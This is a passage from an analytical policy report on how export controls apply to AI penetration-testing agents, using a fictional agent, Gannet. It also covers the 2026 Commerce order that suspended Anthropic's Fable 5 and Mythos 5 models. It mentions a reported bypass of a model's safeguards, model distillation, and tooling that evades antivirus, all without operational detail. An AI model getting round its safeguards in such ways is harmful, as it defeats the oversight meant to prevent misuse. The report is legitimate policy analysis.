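If an item is still controlled at this point, the exporter needs a licence to send it to any country except Canada, unless a licence exception applies. A licence exception is a standing permission to export under stated conditions. The main one here is Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), and whether it applies depends on the country, the recipient and what the exporter knows.

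The United States restricts licence exception ACE by country group and type of customer. ACE is never available for groups E:1 and E:2, which include Iran and Cuba. It is generally unavailable for government bodies of countries in groups D:1 to D:5, a much longer list. Among the D groups, ACE is restricted for private customers only in D:1 and D:5, which include China, and even there the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of US companies more favourably.

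The table shows how these rules apply to a US company that sells a conventional testing tool without encryption, assuming no sanctions or other restrictions apply to the customer.

| Recipient | Can the company use ACE? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Private retailer in Germany | Yes | Private customer outside D:1 and D:5 |
| Private retailer in China | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response | China is in D:1 |
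| Bank in China | Yes | BIS favours banks |
| Private company in Israel | Yes | Israel is in group D, but not in D:1 or D:5 |
| Israeli government ministry | No | Government body of a group D country |
| Chinese engineer at a private US company who sees the source code | Yes | The limit on private customers does not apply to deemed exports |
| Any customer the seller knows will break in without permission | No | Knowledge of unauthorised use |

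The Chinese retailer may want the tool only to test its own network and fix whatever it finds. An ordinary authorised test like this can still require a licence, because BIS says a general wish to improve security is not enough for the disclosure exclusion.

The last row depends on what the seller knows, or has reason to know, about unauthorised use, which includes anything that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Commenters asked when a seller would have "reason to know", and BIS pointed them to its general guidance on knowing one's customer but declined to write guidance specific to security tools. The test applies at the time of export, so a sale does not become unlawful if the customer turns to crime a year later.

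Police who put spyware on a suspect's phone do not have the owner's permission. An American company that sold such spyware to a friendly government's police would therefore seem to need a licence, even if the country and the customer would otherwise qualify.

The current text, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, has not changed since May 2022, and the FAQ's general account of the exception still holds. But the definition of a government recipient is now longer and expressly includes utilities, airlines, ports and railways in which a foreign government holds at least 25% of the votes or can appoint most of the board. An exporter may therefore have to check an airline's ownership before sending it a testing tool.

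### The European and British versions

The European Union adopted the 2013 entries in October 2014, and they took effect at the end of that year, more than seven years before the American rule. Its current law, Regulation 2021/821, lists the same items under the same basic numbers. It has no equivalent of ACE specific to cybersecurity tools. National authorities decide on licences, though the regulation also provides some general authorisations.

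Unlike the US rule, Article 5 of the regulation can require a licence for unlisted cyber-surveillance items if an authority tells the exporter that they may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter must notify the authority if its own checks reveal such a use. The article covers items specially designed for covert surveillance of people, so it fits phone spyware much better than a tool for testing a company's servers.

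Exporters therefore have to look for different kinds of misuse under the two sets of rules. ACE requires them to consider whether the system's owner has agreed, while Article 5 requires them to consider what a government might do to the people it watches.

When Britain left the EU, it kept the older Regulation 428/2009, while the 2021 regulation applies in Northern Ireland, according to the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025). Both regulations' control lists draw on Wassenaar. The definitions in Britain's military list include exchanging software as well as information in incident response, whereas the American definition mentions only information. British exporters can ask the government to classify a product, and Privacy International says officials then consider what its makers originally designed it to do.

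### What have the controls achieved?

The American figures for these controls are forecasts, not counts of licences granted or refused. BIS expected 170 extra licence applications a year. It based 120 of these on actual 2020 shipments under older, related entries, and estimated the other 50 for the new entries on intrusion software, for which no trade data existed. BIS expected another 1,010 shipments under the new entries to qualify for ACE.

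BIS estimated the yearly cost of the paperwork at $2,520 nationwide, or about $15 an application. One commenter called this a gross underestimate but offered no other figure. The commenter was probably right, because BIS counted only about half an hour to fill in each form, and a company may spend far longer working out which entry covers its product and who owns its customer.

Lawyers and officials disagree about how much ACE helps. BIS says the exception permits exports to most destinations. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), a law firm's commentary, argues that it depends so heavily on the facts of each sale that it is useful only for a narrow subset of exports. These views can both be true, because most exports may qualify while a small company without an export lawyer still struggles to establish that its own exports do.

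Some evidence suggests that the early controls discouraged research. In 2015, before the 2017 amendments, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of complying with the Wassenaar rules in Japan. The 2021 American rule drew only 12 comments, compared with almost 300 for the 2015 draft, which suggests that the amendments and ACE had addressed most of the objections.

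One company warned that researchers would be slower to work with foreign bug hunters if they first had to check whether each one was acting for a government. BIS accepted that exporters would sometimes have to check, but it kept the requirement because governments in Country Group D could otherwise obtain the tools through individuals.

The evidence on spyware comes from a few cases. Italy gave Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan, a broad export authorisation in 2015 and revoked it in 2016 after a leak exposed the company's customers. In 2023, after FinFisher had become insolvent, German prosecutors charged four of its former managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey's intelligence service without the required licence.

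These cases show that the controls give a determined government legal power over companies on its territory. The Italian case also shows how much depends on the government, since the same ministry first approved the sales. It is harder to tell whether total sales fell, because customers can buy from sellers in countries outside the arrangement, and Ruohonen and Kimppa wrote in 2019 that knowledge of the offensive security industry remained extremely limited.

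Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software that, without informed permission from a user or administrator, sends out data it did not create. They reasoned that surveillance requires someone to receive the victim's data. This control would fit the original purpose better and spare researchers who study how exploits work. It would do less about other kinds of harm because it would not cover, for example, ransomware that encrypts a company's files but sends nothing out, or the software that delivered it.

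## Which ways of releasing an agent count as an export?

Under US rules, whether a company needs a licence to release an agent depends more on how it releases the agent than on how powerful the agent is. Harrow, the fictional maker of the testing agent Gannet, needs no licence to publish its code worldwide, but it may need one to sell the same code privately to a company in China. BIS wrote its guidance on penetration-testing tools in 2022, before anyone had built such agents, so applying it to Gannet is a matter of interpretation rather than settled law.

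### A published scaffold

If Harrow posts Gannet's source code on a public website, the US export regulations no longer cover that code, so Harrow does not have to work out which entry would have applied or find out who downloads it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the code counts as published only if people can get it without restrictions on passing it on.

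Restricting who can get the code can therefore create work that publishing it openly would avoid. Suppose Harrow worries about criminals and offers the code only to researchers it has vetted, who promise not to share it. The code is then probably not published, so Harrow has to classify it and check each foreign recipient.

Harrow can also export the agent before releasing it. Emailing a private draft to a tester in another country is an export. If a foreign engineer in Harrow's own office reads the source code, that counts as an export to the engineer's country. The licence exception ACE covers most such cases, but not those involving nationals of countries in groups E:1 and E:2, such as Iran. Research that Harrow intends to publish may be exempt.

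### Is an agent "specially designed" for intrusion?

The main entry, 4D004, covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate, direct or deliver intrusion software. Whether a private copy of Gannet needs a licence depends largely on those words. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* sets out a two-stage test for "specially designed".

An item is caught at the first stage if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the function in the entry. Software is also caught if it is for use in or with a product on the control list. At the second stage, software escapes if any one of six exclusions applies. Three of them could matter for an agent:

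- The developer made it as general-purpose software, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
- The developer knew that it would work with both listed and unlisted products.
- It has the same function and performance as software used in an unlisted product that is already in production.

To rely on either of the first two, the developer needs documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts.

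BIS illustrates the first stage with a garage-door opener. The opener's coded signal could set off an explosive charge, but the opener is not specially designed for detonation because its range is short and its coding is simple. A device with a longer range and signals specific to blasting caps would qualify as specially designed.

#### A general model

Unlike the garage-door opener, which performs too poorly to count, the best general models that can write exploits have taken over a hardened practice network. But a model's skill at exploits comes largely from the training that also lets it write and repair ordinary code, so the properties behind that skill are hard to call peculiar to intrusion.

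Even if the model were covered at the first stage, the exclusion for general-purpose software would probably exempt it. A developer that planned for both security customers and other users could try to rely on the exclusion for mixed use. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies the arms trade, notes that controlling every transfer of widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

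#### A model tuned for attack

If Harrow took an open model and trained it further on exploits that evade antivirus products, the result would be closer to the device made for blasting caps. SIPRI suggests looking for evidence of purpose at each stage of development. Basic learning algorithms provide little evidence because they have so many uses, but how a developer selects and labels training data can show what it wants the finished model to do. Harrow's own notes would also be evidence against it.

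The entry also includes the words "or modified", which fit a general model retrained for one purpose. But a model that Harrow tuned only to spot insecure settings and weak passwords might not qualify. It might never generate intrusion software, since logging in with a guessed password does not require any.

#### The scaffold

There is a good argument that a scaffold as simple as Cochise falls outside 4D004, because it could administer servers if given different prompts. Some testing agents also reuse the scaffold of an ordinary coding assistant, and that scaffold might qualify for the exclusion for software already in production. According to BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014), the original purpose does not matter under that exclusion.

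The result changes if Harrow adds a module that disguises payloads and directs the machines they infect, because that is what 4D004 describes. If Harrow promised customers in a brochure that Gannet gets past antivirus products, that would strengthen the case against Harrow, because officials consider marketing plans among other documents.

An agent's abilities come from a combination of parts, which the test can miss. The export regulations define a "system" as any set of parts, including software, that work together to perform a function. BIS could perhaps apply that definition and 4A005, the entry for intrusion systems, if Harrow shipped the scaffold, tools and model as one product. But if customers choose their own model, Harrow exports only the scaffold. Because the test depends on how the scaffold was developed, its classification does not change if a customer later switches to a stronger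 model.

Harrow can ask for an official ruling that Gannet is not specially designed, which BIS says requires the agreement of the Commerce, Defense and State departments. A ruling would settle the question for one version of Gannet, but a new module could reopen it.

### A packaged product and three buyers

Suppose Harrow sells Gannet as a packaged product with private code, including the module for disguised payloads. The classification then runs as follows:

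1. The code is not published, so the export regulations apply.
2. The module generates and directs programs designed to avoid detection, which are intrusion software.
3. Harrow built the module for that purpose, so 4D004 probably covers the product.
4. If the product counts as an encryption item, Harrow has to look to the exception ENC. Otherwise it can look to ACE.

The second and third steps are uncertain. Without the module, Gannet might fall outside the entry, in which case most sales would need no licence. If Gannet includes the module but no encryption, whether a sale needs a licence depends on the buyer.

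#### A foreign bank

A commercial bank is the easiest customer, because ACE gives banks favourable treatment even in China. A state-owned bank seems to qualify too, because eCFR's text of ACE excludes providers of banking services from its definition of a government customer.

A central bank is harder to classify. It provides some banking services, but BIS lists "currency and monetary authorities" among the more sensitive government users. Harrow should ask BIS before selling to one.

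#### A private testing firm in China

License Exception ACE limits exports to private customers in China because China is in Country Groups D:1 and D:5. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that China includes Hong Kong for these purposes.

The allowances for vulnerability disclosure and incident response are for people responsible for repairs, whereas testers mostly find flaws for their clients to fix. The firm might qualify while helping a client repair a particular flaw, but it wants Gannet for all its future work, so Harrow would need a licence.

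The firm's other clients also matter. BIS gives the example of a US specialist training a company's security staff in a D:1 country, with that country's officials and outside experts who advise its government also planning to attend. BIS treats the experts as government users too, because they act on the government's behalf. If the testing firm bought Gannet to work for a ministry, it could lose even the exception for disclosure.

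Sellers also have to track changes to the country groups. Cambodia left D:5 on 3 February 2026, according to BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026). A seller with a private Cambodian customer would still have to check D:1, because the restriction applies to countries in either group.

#### A government ministry

A German ministry could receive the unencrypted product under ACE, because Germany is in none of the D groups. Harrow would need a licence to supply it to a ministry in any D-group country, even if the ministry wanted to test only its own network.

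A narrow exception applies to countries that are also in group A:6, which HSF Kramer's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021) lists as Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. Their national computer emergency teams may receive these tools to respond to incidents or deal with vulnerabilities, and their police and courts may receive digital evidence of certain attacks. The exception does not cover ordinary ministries in those countries.

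#### How encryption changes the answer

Most commercial versions of Gannet would probably use encryption, which moves them to the exception ENC. For this kind of tool, ENC mainly restricts supply to government customers, not private ones in D:1 or D:5. The Chinese testing firm could therefore apparently receive the encrypted product once BIS had classified it, but not the unencrypted one under ACE. The ban on knowingly supplying tools for unauthorised break-ins would still apply.

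The two exceptions also define governments differently. ACE counts some partly state-owned airlines and utilities as government bodies, while ENC excludes transport companies and utilities. Neither exception allows a defence or state security ministry in a D country to receive the product. According to Akin Gump's *Comparison of Encryption and Category 4 Controls and License Exceptions*, ENC requires exporters to report some sales, but ACE does not.

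These differences have little to do with what Gannet can do to a network. They exist because the encryption controls came first.

### A hosted service

Harrow could instead keep Gannet on its own servers. BIS addressed a similar case in 2022, in its answer to a professional tester with clients abroad. It wrote that running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States is not an export. The tester needs no licence for that, wherever the client is.

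According to the same answer, running a tool on a client's computer abroad is not necessarily an export, but downloading the tool to the client's network first may be. A tester who travels with the software on a laptop can usually rely on a separate exception for tools of the trade, but not in E:1 countries.

A hosted agent may also have to send code to its target. This part of the list does not cover exploits, or payloads that are themselves intrusion software, but it would be riskier for the agent to leave a separate, unencrypted control program on the client's network.

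#### Does it matter who directs the agent?

BIS had in mind a professional who chooses each step and runs the software for a client. But a customer in another country might log in to a hosted Gannet, enter a list of addresses and start the attack while nobody at Harrow is watching.

There is a good argument that the answer stays the same. The customer receives results and never holds a copy of Gannet. BIS based its answer on where the software runs and did not say that a US tester must operate it. BIS also says that its regulations control goods, software and technology but not services, and therefore do not cover hacking itself unless someone exports a controlled item in the process.

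However, the guidance addresses one set of facts, and a customer with full control of Gannet gets nearly everything that a buyer of the packaged product would get. The government may also take a broader view of remote access. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to export two hosted models to any foreign person. If access to a model can count as an export, access to an agent might too.

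BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026), however, is weak evidence that BIS does not treat remote use as an export. The rule restricts exports of advanced chips to data centres that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS applied the control to the chips and did not declare remote use to be an export. But the rule concerns data centres outside the United States, so it leaves open how BIS would treat a customer who logs in to a US server.

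The 2022 answer still seems the better guide for a hosted testing agent. Harrow would have a stronger case that it isn't exporting the agent if its staff approved each target and ran the test than if it gave customers a command line. It would also need to keep the source code from customers, because letting a foreign customer read it could itself be an export.

### Downloadable weights

If Harrow publishes a model's weights without restrictions, the exclusion for published material should cover them as it covers published source code. Once the weights are public, controls on the weights themselves can achieve little. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

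The United States briefly listed model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes how it exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The entry would therefore not have stopped Harrow from publishing a tuned version of Gannet's model.

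Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), by the US government's audit office, GAO, explains that the rule still remained legally in effect. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

#### Fine-tuned weights shared in private

Suppose Harrow fine-tunes an open model on its records of past tests and sends the weights privately to a partner in another country. Harrow has not published its version, although the original model is published. Now that 4E091 no longer applies, Harrow has to work out whether the entries for intrusion software cover the weights.

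It is unclear whether weights are software or technology. A computer uses the weights file to produce exploits, which suggests that weights are software under entry 4D004. They could also count as information for developing exploits, which would suggest that they are technology under entry 4E001.c. BIS put its former weights entry in the technology group, and SIPRI thinks the international definition of technology could conceivably include trained models. But SIPRI also notes that controls apply to technology only when it is "required" to reach the listed performance or function. A partner who could write the same exploits with an ordinary model might dispute that the weights are required.

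The classification may make little difference to the partner, because ACE covers both entries. Harrow could send the weights to a private company in Germany without applying for a licence, but would probably need one to send them to a private testing firm in China. Separately, detailed notes in the test records on how to write unpublished exploits may be controlled technology, whether or not Harrow trains a model on them.

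### Can an agent's outputs be controlled technology?

The text Gannet produces might leave the United States even if Gannet itself never does. Just Security argues that export law already covers what AI models write. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, whether or not a person wrote the information.

The Law Reform Institute, which did the research behind the article, worked with a specialist in the State Department's arms rules to test publicly available models from four leading US developers. The researchers asked about several categories of weapons and military equipment. They used no tricks to get past safeguards, and each model still produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. They did not build anything to check whether the information was correct. They also kept the categories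 secret, so the test does not show that the models produced controlled information about intrusion software.

The exclusion for published information may not cover a model's output, because a model can combine scattered public facts into instructions that nobody has published, and its answer to one user is not a publication. Just Security concludes that, for closed models, the most defensible choice of exporter is the company that developed the model and gave the user access. That company could face civil liability even if the user tricked the model.

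#### What this would mean for a test

The controls on intrusion software probably do not cover most outputs of an authorised test, because exploits are not on the control list and reporting a flaw to the people who will fix it counts as vulnerability disclosure.

A tutorial is riskier because if a foreign customer asks Gannet how to write exploits that get past a new protection in Windows, the answer could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Full logs could raise the same problem, since they may record how Gannet worked out an exploit as well as the result. If an agent writes a new program for delivering exploits, 4D004 might cover that program as software.

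The exporter is harder to identify when an agent has several makers. If a German customer runs the packaged product, the model developer's US server sends the text to Germany. If Harrow hosts Gannet, the developer may send the text to Harrow, which passes it on. Each company controls part of the process, and the operator chooses what to ask.

#### Why output controls are hard to apply

Experts can take hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled, while an agent may produce thousands of commands and notes in a night. The answer also depends on the recipient's location and nationality, which users can lie about. Just Security points out that refusing every doubtful request would make models much less useful and give an advantage to foreign competitors without the same restrictions. It recommends that the government concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and accept that filters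 will sometimes fail.

There is a strong legal argument that an agent's outputs can be controlled, because the definition of technology depends on the information, not on who or what produced it. Output controls still look like a weak way to govern testing agents, because they would cover a written explanation of how to build an exploit but not the working exploit, which an attacker would usually rather have.

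### Catch-all controls on end use and end user

An item can need a licence even if it is not on a control list. US catch-all controls cover almost any American goods, software or technology if the exporter knows that someone will use them to develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or certain missiles. These rules date from the early 1990s, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how they could apply to AI.

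Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, as well as certainty. Officials can infer that awareness if an exporter consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. The same definition applies to ACE's ban on supplying tools for unauthorised break-ins. If a customer refuses to say who owns the target addresses and offers extra money to remove Gannet's address checks, Harrow has to resolve those warning signs before it sells, and it cannot protect itself by asking no more questions.

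BIS can also require a licence when the exporter is unaware of any prohibited use or user, by informing the company that a transaction may involve one. Exporters need a licence to supply organisations on the separate Entity List.

Some controls apply to Americans' activities rather than to items. An American may not support a foreign weapons programme of these kinds, even with open-source software or entirely foreign tools. Publishing Gannet would probably not count as support, but helping a foreign missile laboratory to install it might. In December 2022, Congress also authorised controls on Americans' support for foreign military, security and intelligence services more generally. CSET pointed out that officials could use this power when they cannot define a dangerous AI system precisely enough to list it.

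Other countries also have catch-all controls, which SIPRI describes as covering weapons of mass destruction and military uses in places under a UN arms embargo. The EU adds a rule on surveillance.

These controls were designed to restrict states and their weapons programmes. Criminal law might stop Harrow from sending an unlisted version of Gannet to a ransomware gang, but the American weapons rules would not, because the gang is not developing a missile. ACE's ban on unauthorised use addresses this problem more directly, but it applies only to listed products.

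### Likely status of each release form

The table assumes that no sanction, catch-all control or specific notice from BIS applies.

| Release form | Likely status under US rules | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold published as source code | Outside the export rules | Whether anyone may copy it and pass it on |
| Packaged product without intrusion functions | Usually no licence | Whether Harrow built it to generate, deliver or direct intrusion software |
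| Listed, unencrypted product sold to a foreign commercial bank | No licence, except in E:1 and E:2 countries | Whether the customer provides banking services |
| Same product sold to a private testing firm in China | Licence for general use | Whether the firm is responsible for repairing a particular flaw |
| Same product sold to a ministry | Licence if the country is in a D group | The country's current groups |
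| Encrypted version of the product | ENC instead of ACE; fewer limits on private customers | Whether the encryption is usable and the customer is a government body |
| Hosted service run by Harrow's staff | Not an export of the software | Whether the software stays on a US server |
| Hosted service directed by a foreign customer | Probably not an export | Whether officials treat remote access as a transfer |
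| Published weights | Outside the export rules | Whether anyone may copy them and pass them on |
| Fine-tuned weights shared privately | Uncertain; if listed, ACE may still apply | What Harrow tuned the model to do, and who receives it |
| Text the agent produces | Exploits and repair reports usually outside; instructions for writing exploits may be controlled | What the text explains, and whether the recipient will fix a flaw |

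## Can export law restrict access to the model inside the agent?

Export law restricted access to two of Anthropic's models for 18 days in June 2026. The US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use them, although the models stayed on servers that users could reach only over the internet. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

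The episode matters for testing agents such as Gannet, which normally sends its prompts to a closed model. A government that can cut off access to that model can stop Gannet, whether Harrow published, sold or hosted the scaffold, at least until somebody connects a different model.

### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected defenders. A week earlier, a presidential executive order had directed agencies to set up a voluntary process for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release.

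Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. The letter required a licence for any export of either model, and it treated access by a foreign person as an export, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States. According to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced the worldwide shutdown and said the company's other models would stay available.

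Amazon researchers had reported a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest early version of the government's account. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a grave weakness, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). In his letter, Lutnick raised a more specific fear that military-intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He would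 not confirm a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic said that the letter contained no details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It called the bypass narrow and its results minor. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results. It did not mention the refusal that Sacks described.

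Anthropic had a lot to gain from that comparison, so outside confirmation would be useful. The company says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the order and found both extraordinarily strong. If that report is accurate, the order is hard to explain on technical grounds alone.

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a letter allowing a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, apparently because the government knew who would use it. The same day, another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export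 Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day. DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, reported that the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

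Anthropic said that, under the arrangement, it will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. It had already trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

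In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No statute requires Commerce to approve a model before release, but the order had much the same effect for those weeks.

### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, and BIS does not have to invite public comment. Kessler said that other departments also do not necessarily review these letters as they do licence applications. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers.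 It had not previously used one to cover every foreign person worldwide.

The letter cited two provisions:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act** allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations** allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

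The military-intelligence provision fits the fear expressed in the letter, but it is narrower than the order. The order also covered people such as a nurse in Portugal using Fable 5 to write a leaflet. Commerce could reply that Anthropic had no way to tell such a nurse from a Chinese intelligence officer posing as one. Checking users is indeed hard, but an officer could pose as an American just as easily, and the order left Americans free to use the model.

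The provision on emerging technologies fits a worldwide rule better. But Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also did not identify any item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996.

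### Does a reply "release" a model?

Both provisions give Commerce power over exports, so the order's legality depended on whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The letter covered sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreign persons inside the country. The second is a deemed export, which under the regulations requires a "release" of technology or source code.

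When a Canadian engineer in Chicago types a question into Fable 5, the question goes to a server, which runs the model and sends back an answer. She never receives the weights, the source code or a description of the model's design.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is a considerable stretch to call that a release. When BIS revised the definition in 2016, it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports. The engineer's employer does not need a licence to give her a finished program to run, but may need one to show her how it was written.

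BIS had given similar answers about cloud computing. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) sets out three advisory opinions:

| Year | Question put to BIS | BIS's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Does a company that rents out computing power export the technology its customers create with it? | No, the provider is not the exporter |
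| 2011 | Does the provider need licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data? | No |
| 2014 | Does letting foreign customers use software in the cloud count as exporting the software? | No, if they do not download it |

The 2014 opinion is closest to the Fable 5 case, and it is consistent with what BIS told penetration testers in 2022 about running their tools from an American server. Latham & Watkins cautions that each opinion addressed one set of facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules. Still, BIS had left them on its website, and the software industry had relied on them for over a decade.

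#### Could copying make access an export?

Commerce's best argument may rest on distillation, in which someone sends a model very many questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned repeatedly that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce part of a model, access may transfer more than any single answer does.

Harvard Law Review replies that people can also work backwards from object code to source code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulations do not treat handing over object code as a deemed export. The comparison is good but inexact, because distillation copies a model's abilities without recovering how it works. A more practical problem is that the distillation argument concerns people who query a model in bulk to train another one, while the order covered anyone who asked it a single question. A rule based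 on query volume would be narrower, but it could accidentally cover testing agents, since one like Gannet may send thousands of prompts in a night.

#### Could the answers be the export?

Rozenshtein suggests that the argument that a model's answers can be controlled technology might support an order about dangerous outputs. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not any category of answer. To justify banning all access because a few answers are controlled, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate those answers from the rest, a factual question the two sides disputed.

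#### Other laws the government might have used

US sanctions law already covers some cloud services supplied to Russia. However, it bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury office that runs the sanctions also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. A separate emergency order on communications technology was written for imports.

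Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software, because so many people were using the models. This argument looks weak because Anthropic had kept the software itself private. It would have had to argue that giving people access to a model amounts to distributing it, which is close to Commerce's own position.

Commerce's reading therefore looks weak when applied to ordinary users. It is much stronger for the Anthropic staff who handle the weights, because a foreign engineer who can copy the weights could take them out of the country on a disk.

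#### What it would mean for a hosted agent

Suppose a German company logs in to Gannet on Harrow's American server. Harrow's scaffold writes the prompts, sends them to Fable 5 and returns a report on the company's network, so the company never communicates with the model directly. If access to a model is an export, officials would still have to decide whether indirect access through another company's product counts, and Harrow could not safely guess their answer. Mayer Brown warns that companies selling AI tools that find vulnerabilities could face the same treatment if BIS extends the letter's reasoning.

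### Was the order a reasonable precaution?

A government could be unsure of its legal theory and still believe it had to act. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the argument for acting. Export controls have long covered intangible technology, and if officials believe that foreigners may be about to obtain a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop the transfer first and argue about the technical merits later, because a wrongful suspension can be reversed in weeks but an attack can't be undone. Mayer Brown, which is sceptical of the order's breadth, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

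This argument holds only if the danger was new. If other available models could do the same things, as Anthropic reported, a foreign intelligence service lost very little when Fable 5 went offline. Rozenshtein noted at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. He also noted that the Pentagon had tried to brand Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year and that the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the new order. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, but a published standard would have made that easier to rule out.

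The order also hurt people it was meant to protect. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, argues that the order harmed cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Rozenshtein adds that even a narrower control on the weights could have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic argued that the standard the order implied, withdrawing a model over one narrow bypass, would halt nearly all new releases if applied to everyone. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, agrees that no developer can yet make a model impossible to misuse, and prefers layers of protection that make harm harder to do. Anthropic has also said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process set by statute.

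The argument for a short emergency suspension is decent in principle, but it would be more convincing in this case if Commerce had explained what Fable 5 could do that its rivals could not. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary process, which puts some pressure on them to follow it. He did not promise more explanation next time.

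### Legion LegalTech v. United States

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued the government in the federal court in Washington, DC. Legion makes software that drafts and manages legal cases. It had built Fable 5 into its product and employs developers in Canada. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

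Legion mainly claimed that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion made a related argument that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. In its complaint, Legion also relied on the protection for informational materials.

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and there seems to be no published ruling on the merits. Courts usually decline to rule on an order that no longer exists. Legion could argue that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing it, but a judge might still want to wait until he does. So whether access is an export remains unsettled, and a company like Harrow has to weigh the old advisory opinions against an abandoned letter.

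### Rules written for models and remote access

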